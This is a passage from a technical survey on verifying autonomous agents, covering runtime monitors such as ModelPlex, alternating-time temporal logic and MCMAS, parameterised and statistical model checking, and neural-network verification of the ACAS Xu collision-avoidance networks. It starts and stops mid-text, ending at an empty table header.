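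The 2018 version, which used a slightly different pair of constraints, cut the cruise control check from 949 states to 355. For the rover, whether there was a proof at all depended on the assumptions.

The most instructive experiment used a version of the cruise control program that was changed to always obey the driver. The property to be checked was roughly that the car will keep returning to a state in which it believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. Without constraints, the property is false, because a driver who keeps accelerating in a dangerous situation prevents the car from braking. With the constraint that drivers accelerate only when it is safe, AJPF verified the property. Ferrando and colleagues then ran the program in a motorway simulator and caused a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. The monitor immediately reported the violation and showed which constraint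 had failed.

The other cruise control constraint is questionable too. Ferrando and colleagues explain it by saying that a car must accelerate to reach the speed limit, but the constraint requires the *driver* to have accelerated, and a cruise control system can accelerate by itself. The checker therefore did not check an ordinary kind of journey, and the monitor should report a violation the first time the car reaches the limit without the driver having accelerated. EAASL can express the intended version, in which the car performs the action "accelerate" first. An engineer who ran the monitor in early tests would discover the mistake, correct the constraint and repeat the proof, as Ferrando and colleagues recommend.

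The monitor adds little overhead. It took about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the cruise control agent and 0.68 for the rover, whether it had seen ten events or 500, and it hardly changed memory use. These figures measure how fast it processes an event, not how soon it detects a fault. In the rover simulation, Ferrando and colleagues made the mast fail to open. The missing belief was not an event, so the monitor reported nothing until the rover's next action. If that action had been to drive under a low rock with the mast in an unknown position, the warning would have come too late to be useful.

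Both case studies are simulations. Ferrando and colleagues have not yet proved that the Java environment permits exactly the same behaviour as the trace expression, and they leave open how to distinguish dangerous violations from harmless ones.

### Monitors derived from a proof

The state of a car or a water tank changes continuously, so its monitor has to compare measurements, and the right comparison is hard to guess. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the comparison from the proved model with a theorem prover.

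Their example is a tank with water level x and maximum level m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the level and chooses a flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. The model requires −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, so the tank can't overflow before the next measurement. A theorem prover confirms that the level stays between 0 and m. But the proof assumes that the level changes by exactly f per second, and a real valve may stick.

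It might seem enough to monitor the level and raise an alarm if it exceeds m. Mitsch and Platzer reject this because the water would already be on the floor. They ask instead whether some run of the model could lead from the previous measurement to the current one. That question is too slow to answer on a running system, so the theorem prover reduces it in advance to simple arithmetic. If t seconds have passed, the conditions are:

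- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x_old)/ε
- x_new = x_old + f·t
- x_old ≥ 0, x_new ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

Since the prover derives these conditions step by step, it also proves that any pair of measurements that passes them fits the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to a set of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains that if a pair passes and the earlier state met the starting conditions of the proof, the proof's guarantee holds for the later state.

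Mitsch and Platzer use the conditions at different moments. A *controller monitor* checks a command before it reaches the valve and replaces it if the model does not allow it, so the controller can be unverified or learned. A *model monitor* checks afterwards whether the water behaved as predicted. A *prediction monitor* checks whether the command would still be safe if the physics deviated from the model by a stated amount.

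Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9.5, and the next measurement is one second away. The controller monitor accepts a flow of up to 0.5 litres per second. If the valve actually delivers 0.6, the tank will contain 10.1 litres by the time the model monitor reports a discrepancy. A prediction monitor that allows for an error of 0.1 litres per second would have accepted at most 0.4, and the tank would not have overflowed. That margin is an environment assumption, and the engineer has to get it from measurements of real valves. The exact equation for x_new also needs some tolerance in practice, because ripples on the water would otherwise set off the alarm.

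The idea of handing control to a simpler, trusted controller is older than ModelPlex. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with Simplex, a 1990s design, and says the main differences are that ModelPlex proves its monitors correct and checks the physical model as well as the controller. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended the chain of proofs down to the executable program and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs do not show that the physical environment matches the model, so the monitors check that during operation.

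### Late warnings, blind spots and safe fallbacks

At the crossing, a monitor of a few lines of code can compare the person's successive positions and report any jump from AWAY to IN. If the robot has just started when the person jumps, the report comes too late to prevent the collision. But most jumps may happen at other times. Suppose the robot starts in one out of five steps that begin with the person AWAY, and that jumps are independent of its starts. The first jump then has an 80% chance of happening when the robot is not starting, so a robot that stops using the crossing after the first jump it sees has the same chance of stopping before it hits anyone. In the other 20% of cases, the first jump causes a collision.

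The monitor can warn earlier if the camera can measure speeds 30 metres up the street. It can then report, before the robot moves, that a cyclist is going to break the assumption. This adds the assumption that nobody beyond the camera's range reaches the crossing in time, and it requires the camera to see past parked vans.

A monitor can check only what the sensors measure. If the camera reports AWAY for a person at the kerb, the recorded sequence looks normal and no alarm goes off. If no sensor measures ice, the monitor can detect only that the robot is taking too long to cross, and by then it is already sliding. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state. It also notes that a fault in the physical model shows up through its effects, so the guarantee of recovery assumes a fallback that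 acts when the deviation begins. The monitor also misses anything that happens between two measurements, unless the engineer can limit how far the system may stray in that time.

Finally, the system needs a way to respond to an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee a safe fallback only if the real system stays within a known distance of the model. Beyond that, the fallback is a best effort. For the crossing robot, the right response depends on where it is. It can wait at the kerb, but in the middle of the crossing, stopping may be the worst option, and it might do better to carry on to the other side. An engineer has to choose and verify these responses in advance, including those of a shield. The model that justifies the fallback must also hold in the conditions that set off the alarm. For example, a fallback that relies on stopping within one metre is sound when the robot meets a cyclist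 on a dry road, but not when the alarm was caused by ice that made the robot late, because the robot can't stop that quickly on ice.

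## Checking several agents at once

When a second robot uses the crossing, each robot becomes part of the other's environment. Suppose the crossing is too narrow for two robots, and robot R1 starts on the north side and R2 on the south. At each step, each robot chooses to go or wait. If only one goes, it gets across and drives off. If both go, they jam in the middle and have to reverse to where they started.

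Suppose R1 goes at once and R2 waits until R1 is across. A model checker confirms that the robots never jam. This proof relies on R2 waiting, just as the earlier proof relied on a limit on how fast people approach. But waiting delays R2, so it learns to go at once as well. The robots then jam at the first step, although R1 and the street have not changed. If both robots learn from the jam that they should wait, neither gets across. Each robot learns from the other's past behaviour, and its learning changes what the other will face next.

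A verifier who models R2's current policy can prove a lot about R1, but the proof no longer applies once R2 learns a new policy. If the model lets R2 do anything, the proof still applies after R2 learns, but the verifier can prove much less. R1's only sure way to avoid a jam is then to let R2 go first, even if R2 never goes. Useful claims about groups of agents usually fall between these extremes, and the verifier has to check them on models that grow very quickly.

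### Fourteen million joint states

In the original, wider crossing, five robots and ten people can each be in one of three states or positions, which gives 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 joint states. A laptop can still list them, but each further robot or person triples the number. The steps between states are a bigger problem, because the model permits about 69 billion joint steps even if robots start only when all ten people are AWAY and people move only between adjacent positions.

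This growth also limits how often anyone can repeat the check. If one of the five robots changes its plan, the verifier has to search the joint model again, including the four robots that did not change.

### What a coalition can bring about

At the narrow crossing, "the robots never jam" is false if both can act as they like. "It is possible that both get across" is true, but it depends on R2's cooperation. It is more useful to know what R1 can achieve whatever R2 does. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) proposed a logic, ATL, for such claims. Its main operator is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is any group of agents, called a coalition. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ holds if the agents in A have strategies that make φ true whatever the other agents do.

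| Formula | Meaning | At the narrow crossing |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ □¬jam | No jam happens, whatever anybody does | False |
| ⟨⟨R1⟩⟩ □¬jam | R1 can prevent jams by itself | True: it can wait |
| ⟨⟨R1⟩⟩ ◇across₁ | R1 can get itself across | False: R2 may go whenever R1 does |
| ⟨⟨R1, R2⟩⟩ (¬jam U both across) | Together they can avoid jams until both are across | True: they can take turns |

To check the third formula, the model checker works backwards. It starts with the states in which R1 is already across, then adds every state from which R1 has a move that leads into this set whatever R2 does. One such state is the one in which R2 has crossed and driven off, because R1 can then go. The starting state doesn't qualify, because if R1 goes, R2 may go too, and if R1 waits, R2 may also wait. The checker finds no other state to add, so the formula is false at the start.

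Older temporal logics can express only what happens on every run or on some run, which was a limitation when engineers verified a protocol for Gigamax, a machine whose processors share memory. They wanted to show that no processor is ever permanently locked out, but their formula required only that all the processors could cooperate to let processor *a* eventually read and write. Alur and colleagues point out that the ATL version is closer to the informal requirement, because it requires that *a* can do this whatever the other processors do.

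Even when agents choose simultaneously, ATL as Alur and colleagues define it has the coalition commit to its moves at each step before the opponents pick theirs. R2 can therefore match every move that R1 makes. If R1 instead tosses a coin at each step and R2 can't see the result before choosing, there is a 50% chance that exactly one robot goes, whatever R2 chooses. With probability 1, one of them eventually gets across, and if it is R2, R1 can then go. Probabilistic ATL (PATL) expresses such claims by adding a probability bound to the coalition operator. But tossing a coin doesn't prevent jams, because if R2 goes at the first step, R1 has a 50% chance of meeting it.

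### What the agents know

A strategy is useful only if the agent can tell when to apply it, so many verifiers add knowledge operators to ATL. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) uses a standard definition, in which agent *i* knows φ, written Kᵢφ, if φ is true in every reachable state that looks the same to *i* as the current one. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) adds knowledge operators to ATL for agents described as communicating processes.

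Suppose R1's camera covers the street to the left and R2's covers the street to the right. When the whole street is empty, neither robot knows it, because someone may be coming from the side it can't see. However, the robots have *distributed knowledge* that the street is empty, since anyone who combined their views would know. If they exchange pictures, each may come to know it. *Common knowledge* is stronger, because each must also know that the other knows, and so on without end.

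The beliefs in a Gwendolen program are stored entries that may be wrong. The checker works out knowledge in this sense from the model, whether or not the agent stores anything, and within the model this knowledge is always true. Knowledge therefore depends on the environment model. If nobody in the model can get from AWAY to IN in one step, a robot whose camera correctly shows the person AWAY knows that the person will not be IN at the next step. If the verifier adds cyclists who can do so, the robot no longer knows this, although its camera and program are unchanged.

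### Limited sight and unlimited memory

If every agent sees the complete state, an algorithm by Alur and colleagues can check an ATL formula in time proportional to the size of the explicit model and the length of the formula. They add that the number of states is typically exponential in the length of the description that an engineer writes, so the algorithm doesn't avoid the 69 billion steps.

Agents with limited sight make the problem harder. Suppose a van hides part of the street, so the robot can't tell whether the person is AWAY or NEAR. The plan "start if the person is AWAY, wait if the person is NEAR" would be safe, but the robot can't carry it out. A strategy is *uniform* if it prescribes the same action in all situations that look the same to the agent. For agents without memory, a checker can in principle try every uniform strategy. An agent with ten distinguishable situations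 and two actions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, and five such agents have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Wojciech Jamroga and Jürgen Dix showed in 2006 that checking memoryless agents with limited sight is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

An agent that remembers everything it has seen may act differently after each of infinitely many histories. Model checking ATL is then undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model. Alur and colleagues reported this result, based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it formally in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

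The proof translates any Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) into a game for three agents. Agents 1 and 2 are a team, and agent 3 chooses between branches of the game. Each team member sees only whether one particular signal is on, so many different histories look the same to it, and it must act the same way after each of those. The histories of a given length represent the cells of the machine's tape. Neighbouring histories look the same to one team member, so the action that is right for one cell must also occur at its neighbour, which carries information along the tape. The team can avoid an error state forever if and only if the machine never halts. No algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts, so none can decide in general whether the team can avoid the error state.

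In this construction, neither teammate sees everything the other sees, as with two robots watching opposite ends of a street. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, recover decidability for systems with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each one sees at least as much as the next. A system would fit this pattern if a supervisor received every robot's pictures and the robots below it were ranked in the same way. Another remedy is to limit the agents' memory.

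The choice of logic also affects how long checking takes. ATL allows only one temporal operator directly after each coalition operator, while ATL\* allows combinations, such as "R1 can get across, provided that the street is clear infinitely often". Checking an ATL\* formula can take time doubly exponential in its length, because the task is close to writing a program from a specification.

| Logic and agents | Cost of model checking |
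|---|---|
| ATL, agents see everything | Polynomial in the explicit model |
| ATL, limited sight, no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| ATL, limited sight, perfect memory | Undecidable |
| ATL\*, agents see everything | Doubly exponential time |

### MCMAS

The best-known model checker for these logics is MCMAS, an open-source program by Lomuscio and colleagues. Users describe each agent in its input language by giving the agent's local states, its possible actions, a protocol that lists the actions it may take in each local state, and a rule for its next local state, which may depend on the actions of all the agents. MCMAS treats the environment as agent 0.

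The rule for the next state must be deterministic, so a pedestrian who may either stay or step forward has to be an agent with two actions (or part of agent 0). The verifier must then keep the pedestrian out of the coalition. Otherwise the formula is ⟨⟨R1, pedestrian⟩⟩ □¬(CROSS ∧ IN), which is true even for a robot that pays no attention, because the members of a coalition cooperate.

MCMAS can check strategies with or without the uniformity requirement, under which an agent must take the same action in situations it can't tell apart. Without this requirement, MCMAS may report that agents can achieve a goal when they could do so only by guessing correctly. Lomuscio and colleagues say that uniform strategies are usually the relevant ones, because they describe what the agents can enforce. In MCMAS, a strategy depends only on the agent's current local state. To give an agent memory, the verifier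 has to add a bounded record of the past to that state, which makes the model larger.

If a coalition can achieve its goal, MCMAS can output a strategy for doing so. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) uses such strategies as plans for BDI agents. In its example, two agents search a grid of twelve squares for treasure, and each may mine only once. The environment agent records where both of them are and whether someone has mined the treasure. The resulting plan works for every behaviour in the model.

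MCMAS doesn't support full ATL\*. *ATL\*AS* (2025) presents a tool for that logic and states that no earlier tool had checked it directly over infinite runs.

### Storing and shrinking the model

MCMAS represents sets of joint states as ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions, instead of listing the states one by one. With five robots and ten people, 14,100,075 joint states have at least one person on the crossing. A diagram can describe this set by asking whether person 1 is IN, then whether person 2 is IN, and so on up to person 10.

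This symbolic representation is exact, so the answer is as reliable as before, but nobody can guarantee in advance that it will save space. The diagram can become enormous if the questions are in a bad order or if every part of the system depends on every other. Lomuscio and colleagues write that symbolic methods, abstraction and other techniques have made it possible to verify systems with 10²⁵ states and beyond. Just 53 robots and people with three states each would exceed that number.

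Abstraction removes distinctions that the property doesn't need, as when the earlier model tracked only the nearest person. It also rarely matters which robot is waiting, only how many are:

| What the model records | Joint states |
|---|---|
| The state of each robot and the position of each person | 14,348,907 |
| How many robots are in each state and how many people are in each position | 1,386 |
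| How many robots are in each state and where the nearest person is | 63 |

We can use the 63-state model to show that no robot is ever on the crossing with a person, but we can't state in it that robot 3 eventually gets across, because the model no longer represents robot 3 individually.

Counting works only if the robots are interchangeable, and they no longer are once each learns from its own experience. The verifier can restore the symmetry with the same over-approximation as for a single learner, in which every robot *may* start when the nearest person is AWAY but none has to. If the robots' policies are trained networks, even checking that they take only the steps this model allows is difficult.

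### Promises between agents

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the product by checking each agent separately, using an assumption about the other agents in place of their models. If R1 satisfies P whenever its surroundings satisfy A, and those surroundings do satisfy A, then P holds for the whole system. The earlier proof about the robot that searches for a person and the robot that lifts rubble followed this pattern.

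At the narrow crossing, R1 could promise to go only on even-numbered steps and R2 only on odd-numbered ones. A checker can test each promise on one robot alone, and together the two promises rule out jams. This suits agents that learn, because R2 can change anything else about its behaviour without affecting R1's proof. If R2 changes in a way that might break its promise, the checker has to recheck only R2. But someone has to invent promises that are strong enough to prove the property and weak enough for the agents to keep. The robots also lose time when one waits through a turn that the other doesn't use.

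The reasoning becomes circular when each promise depends on the other. Suppose the robots keep their step counters aligned by exchanging messages, so that R1's counter is right as long as R2's messages have been right so far, and vice versa. The argument is still valid if both counters start right. If both are right up to step *n*, both are right at step *n* + 1, so there is no first step at which either can go wrong.

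The same argument fails for promises that something will eventually happen. Such a promise isn't broken at any particular step, so ruling out a first failure doesn't prove that it is kept. Suppose R1 promises to eventually go if R2 does, and R2 promises to eventually go if R1 does. If both wait forever, they keep their promises but neither gets across. The verifier needs an extra argument, such as one based on a rule that R1 goes first if both have waited for ten steps.

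ATL has an advantage when verifiers combine results about single agents. Alur and colleagues observe that if an agent modelled in an unrestricted environment can reach a goal whatever happens around it, it can still do so as part of a larger system. A result showing only that the agent might reach the goal isn't guaranteed to carry over, because the added agents may prevent it.

### Groups of any size

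An operator may not know how many robots will use a crossing, and the size of a rescue swarm can change between missions. Checking groups of one, two and three robots isn't enough, because a fourth might cause a new problem, and nobody can check every size separately.

Parameterised model checking treats the number of agents as unknown. In the thesis *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros (2015) describes the agents by a common template and looks for a *cutoff*, a number *c* such that if the property holds for the systems with up to *c* agents, it holds for every larger system too.

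Suppose a signal lets one robot at a time onto the narrow crossing and may also pause for any length of time. The property to check is that two robots are never on the crossing together. Any violation involves two particular robots. Deleting all the others from the run, and having the signal pause whenever it was serving a deleted robot, gives a possible run of a two-robot system with the same violation. Two is therefore a cutoff, so checking the system with two robots is enough to verify the property for any number of robots.

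Cutoffs need this kind of argument because guesses based on small cases can be wrong. For example, a signal at a wide crossing might let people walk when its count of robots on the crossing is zero. If the counter has only two bits, it goes from 3 back to 0 when the fourth robot enters. Checks with one, two and three robots would all pass, but the signal would let people walk while four robots were on the crossing.

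Kouvaros gives procedures that find cutoffs automatically. For agents that all act at every step, his method is sound and complete. For agents that take turns in any order, the general procedure is sound but incomplete. Any cutoff it returns is correct, but it may not find one. He also gives more efficient procedures for three narrower classes of these turn-taking systems. The properties being checked can refer to time and knowledge, but not to the strategies that ATL describes.

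He implemented the methods in MCMAS-P, an extension of MCMAS, and applied them to foraging robots and to Alpha and Beta, two algorithms that keep a swarm together. A positive result covers swarms of every size, which testing with a fixed number of robots can't do. It covers only swarms that fit the template, though, so if robots learn different habits, the template has to permit all of them. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* describes MCMAS-P as experimental and also offers MCMAS-OP, a separate experimental tool for open multi-agent systems.

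### Sampling instead of searching

Statistical model checking gives up the exhaustive search. The verifier runs the model many times with random choices and counts how often the property holds. By a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding, the observed share is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, after

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, this gives 18,445 runs. The number doesn't depend on how many states the model has, so an eleventh person at the crossing just makes each run slightly slower.

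This independence from size makes the method suitable for large groups, but the verifier must assign a probability to every choice, including what pedestrians do and which robot moves first. The result therefore holds only if the other agents behave as the verifier expects, rather than whatever they do. If R2 learns a new policy, the old samples no longer apply to it. Rare events also require many runs. An error of 0.01 is too large for estimating a collision risk of one in a million, and reducing the error even to 0.001 takes about 1.8 million runs. Each run must also end, so the verifier usually checks whether something happens "within a stated time" rather than "eventually".

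### Agents that regroup while they run

The models so far have fixed connections between agents, but many adaptive systems change their own structure. For example, a robot may join a team, use its radio channel and then leave. *Language Support for Verifying Reconfigurable Interacting Systems*, by Abd Alrahman, Azzopardi and colleagues, presents R-CHECK, a language and model checker for such systems. An agent in R-CHECK can store a channel's name in a variable, send the name to other agents and stop listening by clearing the variable, so regrouping is an ordinary step in the model.

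In their case study, three clients want to rent computers from a manager. There are two fast machines and one standard machine. All the clients start on the same channel to the manager. One client broadcasts "reserve", and the other clients disconnect from that channel. The reserving client then asks the manager for a machine, and the manager forwards the request to the fast machines. A free machine replies with the name of its private channel. The client releases the manager's channel for the others and completes the purchase privately.

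A message on a group channel goes through only when every agent connected to that channel is ready to receive it. A machine accepts the message "full" only if it is already taken, so "full" can go through only when both fast machines are taken. The manager then tries the standard one. The group does this without a list of which machines are free.

Properties in R-CHECK can refer to messages as well as states. For example, the verifier can specify that whenever client 1 sends "reserve", it eventually sends "release", so that it never blocks the others permanently. An earlier version could refer only to labelled lines of the program, which showed that a client was able to send a request but not that it had sent one. The new version adds a variable to the model for each kind of message that a property mentions, then passes the model to an existing model checker, nuXmv. Checking is PSPACE-complete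 in the size of the formula and of the extended system description, so it may take exponential time. Abd Alrahman and colleagues say that R-CHECK is intended for small systems.

If no agent can send anything, the system is deadlocked and the translated model repeats its last state forever. An invariance property such as "two clients never get the same machine" can therefore hold because the system has frozen. Checking a response property such as "every request eventually gets a connection" would reveal the problem.

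R-CHECK covers every regrouping that the agents' programs allow, but the designer has to write those programs in advance.

### Strategies that tolerate wrong probabilities

A group of agents also has to cope with errors in the estimated probabilities of its environment. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, use PATL while allowing for such errors. They say that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied ATL goals in probabilistic multi-agent systems whose probabilities are not fixed.

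In their example, two companies share a river. At each step, each company either treats its waste water or discharges it untreated. If the water quality is normal and both treat, it becomes high. If only one treats, it becomes high or low with equal probability. A company alone can therefore guarantee a 50% chance of high quality at the next step, whatever the other does:

⟨⟨company 1⟩⟩^{≥0.5} (next: high)

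This guarantee holds whatever the other company learns, because the formula treats it as an opponent. Suppose the verifier had instead modelled the other company as a random process that treats its water 80% of the time, based on past records. The chance of high quality would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, but that figure would be wrong as soon as the company learned that discharging is cheaper.

The model of the river may also be wrong. If each transition probability may be off by up to ε = 0.05, the chance of high quality when only one company treats could be as low as 45%, so the guarantee of 50% fails. If both companies treat, they can still guarantee a 95% chance. This representation of uncertainty is cautious because each probability varies separately, as in an interval MDP.

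A single cause often affects several probabilities at once, which Berthon, Katoen and colleagues represent with shared parameters. Suppose that, when only one company treats its water, water quality rises from normal to high with probability 0.5 + *x* and stays high with probability 0.75 − *x*, where *x* lies between 0 and 0.25. A company that treats its water at both steps then has at least a 37.5% chance of high quality two steps later, because when one probability is low, the other is high. If the verifier let each probability vary independently between 0.5 and 0.75, the guarantee would fall to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

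To avoid undecidability, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues limit how much the coalition can remember. Its strategies are small automata with a fixed number of memory states, which is more flexible than remembering the last *k* observations. A robot with two memory states can remember whether it has ever seen a cyclist, whereas a robot that stores only its last hundred observations forgets any cyclist it saw before those.

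They prove upper bounds on the difficulty of checking that a claim holds for all permitted errors:

| Permitted errors | Reaching a goal, for every strategy of a single agent | PATL with bounded memory |
|---|---|---|
| Each probability may be off by up to ε | P | Σ₂ᴾ |
| A fixed number of shared parameters | NP ∩ co-NP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| Any number of shared parameters | ∀ℝ | Σ₃ℝ |

P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Σ₂ᴾ contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?", with choices and replies of limited size. ∀ℝ and Σ₃ℝ contain problems about all or some real numbers, which are generally much harder to solve. The Σ₂ᴾ results require the coalition to use deterministic strategies, while the last result allows random ones. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues do not prove matching lower bounds, so faster methods may exist.

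The paper argues that these results are compatible with existing verification technology but reports no implementation. The bounds also assume that someone has already written out the full model, including all its joint states.

In its security example, the paper proposes to verify that an attacker has no strategy for gaining unauthorised access with probability at least 0.2, even if the chances of success or detection change. The attacker is the coalition in this formula, and the logic limits the coalition's memory, so the formula doesn't cover attackers with better memory. It also only rules out strategies that guarantee at least a 20% chance whatever the defenders do. An attacker may still have a much better chance against defenders who make mistakes.

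## Checking agents whose decisions come from a trained network

Once engineers freeze a trained policy, it is a fixed function with no written rules, so the verifier must analyse the network to determine which steps the agent can take.

Suppose the crossing robot has a network that takes the distance and speed of the nearest person and outputs "start" or "wait". The claim "whenever the person is within 3 metres, the output is 'wait'" is an input-output property, which concerns a single run of the network and doesn't cover what happens in the street. The claim that the robot is never on the crossing with a person is a closed-loop property. The network's output moves the robot, the person moves as well, and the network then gets a new input, so the verifier has to follow the network and the environment model together over many steps. Published proofs about networks often establish only input-output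 properties, and readers easily mistake them for proofs of closed-loop properties.

### Collision avoidance for drones

The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a system under development that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its designers computed the best advice in advance from a Markov decision process and stored it in a table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks that imitate it and together take up less than 3 megabytes.

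Each network takes five numbers: the intruder's distance, bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks runs. That network scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. A strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

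In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved input-output properties of these networks. Each network has 300 hidden nodes that apply the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), so every node is either active and passes its value on, or inactive and outputs 0. Once we fix which nodes are active, the network is a set of linear equations, which the standard simplex method can solve. But there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive nodes, too many to check one by one.

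Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. If none exists, the property holds. It treats each node's value before and after the ReLU as two separate variables, and temporarily allows them to take values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. Katz and colleagues work through a tiny network that computes y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), asking whether y can be at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1.

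1. Every variable starts at 0, so y is too small. The algorithm raises y to 0.5.
2. The equation for y no longer balances, so it raises the first node's output to 0.5.
3. That node's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. It raises the input to 0.5.
4. This forces x to be 0.5 and the second node's input to be −0.5, with output 0. Everything now fits, so the answer is yes.

The algorithm did not have to guess which nodes were active, and in the ACAS Xu experiments it did so only after repairing the same node five times. Settling about 10% of the nodes this way was often enough to determine the rest.

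Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 h |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Fails for 35 | 23 h |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds | 7.8 h |
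| Large vertical separation: the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails | 11 h |

The failures in the second row were acceptable, because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice. The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the table, and the remedy was to retrain the network. The implementation used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues say their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a sound result.

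The property in the third row, which sounds most like a safety claim, covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. They are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the drone less than 30 feet sideways in that time, and a near mid-air collision is officially anything closer than 500 feet. If the two are at the same altitude, the network's advice is correct but comes too late to prevent a near mid-air collision. Katz and colleagues do not claim that following the advice avoids collisions, and leave showing this to future work.

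### Closing the loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the compressed network keeps a drone from colliding with an intruder. Their environment model makes this easier by assuming that both aircraft fly at constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect and the drone follows all advice instantly. The model under-approximates what can happen in real airspace, so a proof would provide little evidence of safety there, but a counterexample would mean that the system fails even under these easy conditions.

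Their method rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network sees them. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, and the verifier can simply run it on them. The search goes backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all collision states into small regions. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each region, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
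3. Run the network on every grid cell that overlaps this earlier set, and keep the cells where it gives the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from those cells. If none remain, the region is safe. If the search gets back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, there is a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the paths on the original networks without rounding and found collisions there too. In one collision, the drone was already moving away from the line of an intruder behind it, and the advice turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing jumped from −π to π. These values describe the same direction but are at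 opposite ends of the network's input range.

The check succeeded on the rounded system for a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after examining 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It failed again for speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, with a real counterexample at 964.1 feet per second.

The successful proof has two limits besides the generous assumptions. It covers only the system with rounding, so the drone would have to round its inputs in flight. It also checks for collisions only once a second. A fast drone and an oncoming intruder can close at 2,400 feet per second and cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, between two checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

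Random simulation is a weak substitute for the backward search. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in an earlier safety evaluation. On average, a batch contained 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their altitudes were converging, or about one collision every 14 batches. No simulated collision in the converging case involved a drone faster than 343 feet per second, though the backward search had found one at 964.

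Related systems have passed closed-loop checks. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports safety proofs for networks inspired by the same family of systems, under limits on how the aircraft move, and finds that relaxing those limits can lead to unsafe encounters. Its method can also include pilot delay and sensor error. Bak and Tran compare the speed of their method with a proof from this line of work that fixed both aircraft's speeds and took 227 processor-hours. For the same speeds and larger networks, their method took 60.6 seconds on 128 processors, or at most 2.2 processor-hours, which is roughly a hundredth of the processor time. However, the older method can handle uncertainties that theirs leaves out.

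### When the states can be listed

If the environment is already an MDP with a finite list of states, the verifier can turn it into a Markov chain by running the network on each state, without looking inside the network.

At the crossing, the verifier starts from (WAIT, AWAY) and runs the network on that state. Suppose the network outputs "start". The verifier then adds only the outcomes of starting: (CROSS, AWAY) with probability 0.9, (CROSS, NEAR) with 0.099 and (CROSS, IN) with 0.001. It repeats this process for each new state until no new states appear. The finished chain contains only states that this policy can reach, and a probabilistic model checker computes the risk on it.

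*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) does this for teams of agents that learned to cooperate. Each agent has its own network and sees only part of the state. At every state, a program gives each network its agent's view and combines the resulting actions into one joint action. The tool is COOL-MC, which the blood-platelet study also used. The benchmarks were machines that share manufacturing jobs, trains that have to reach their stations, and the dining philosophers, who sit around a table and each need both neighbouring forks to eat.

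| Benchmark | States in the full MDP | States in the chain | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
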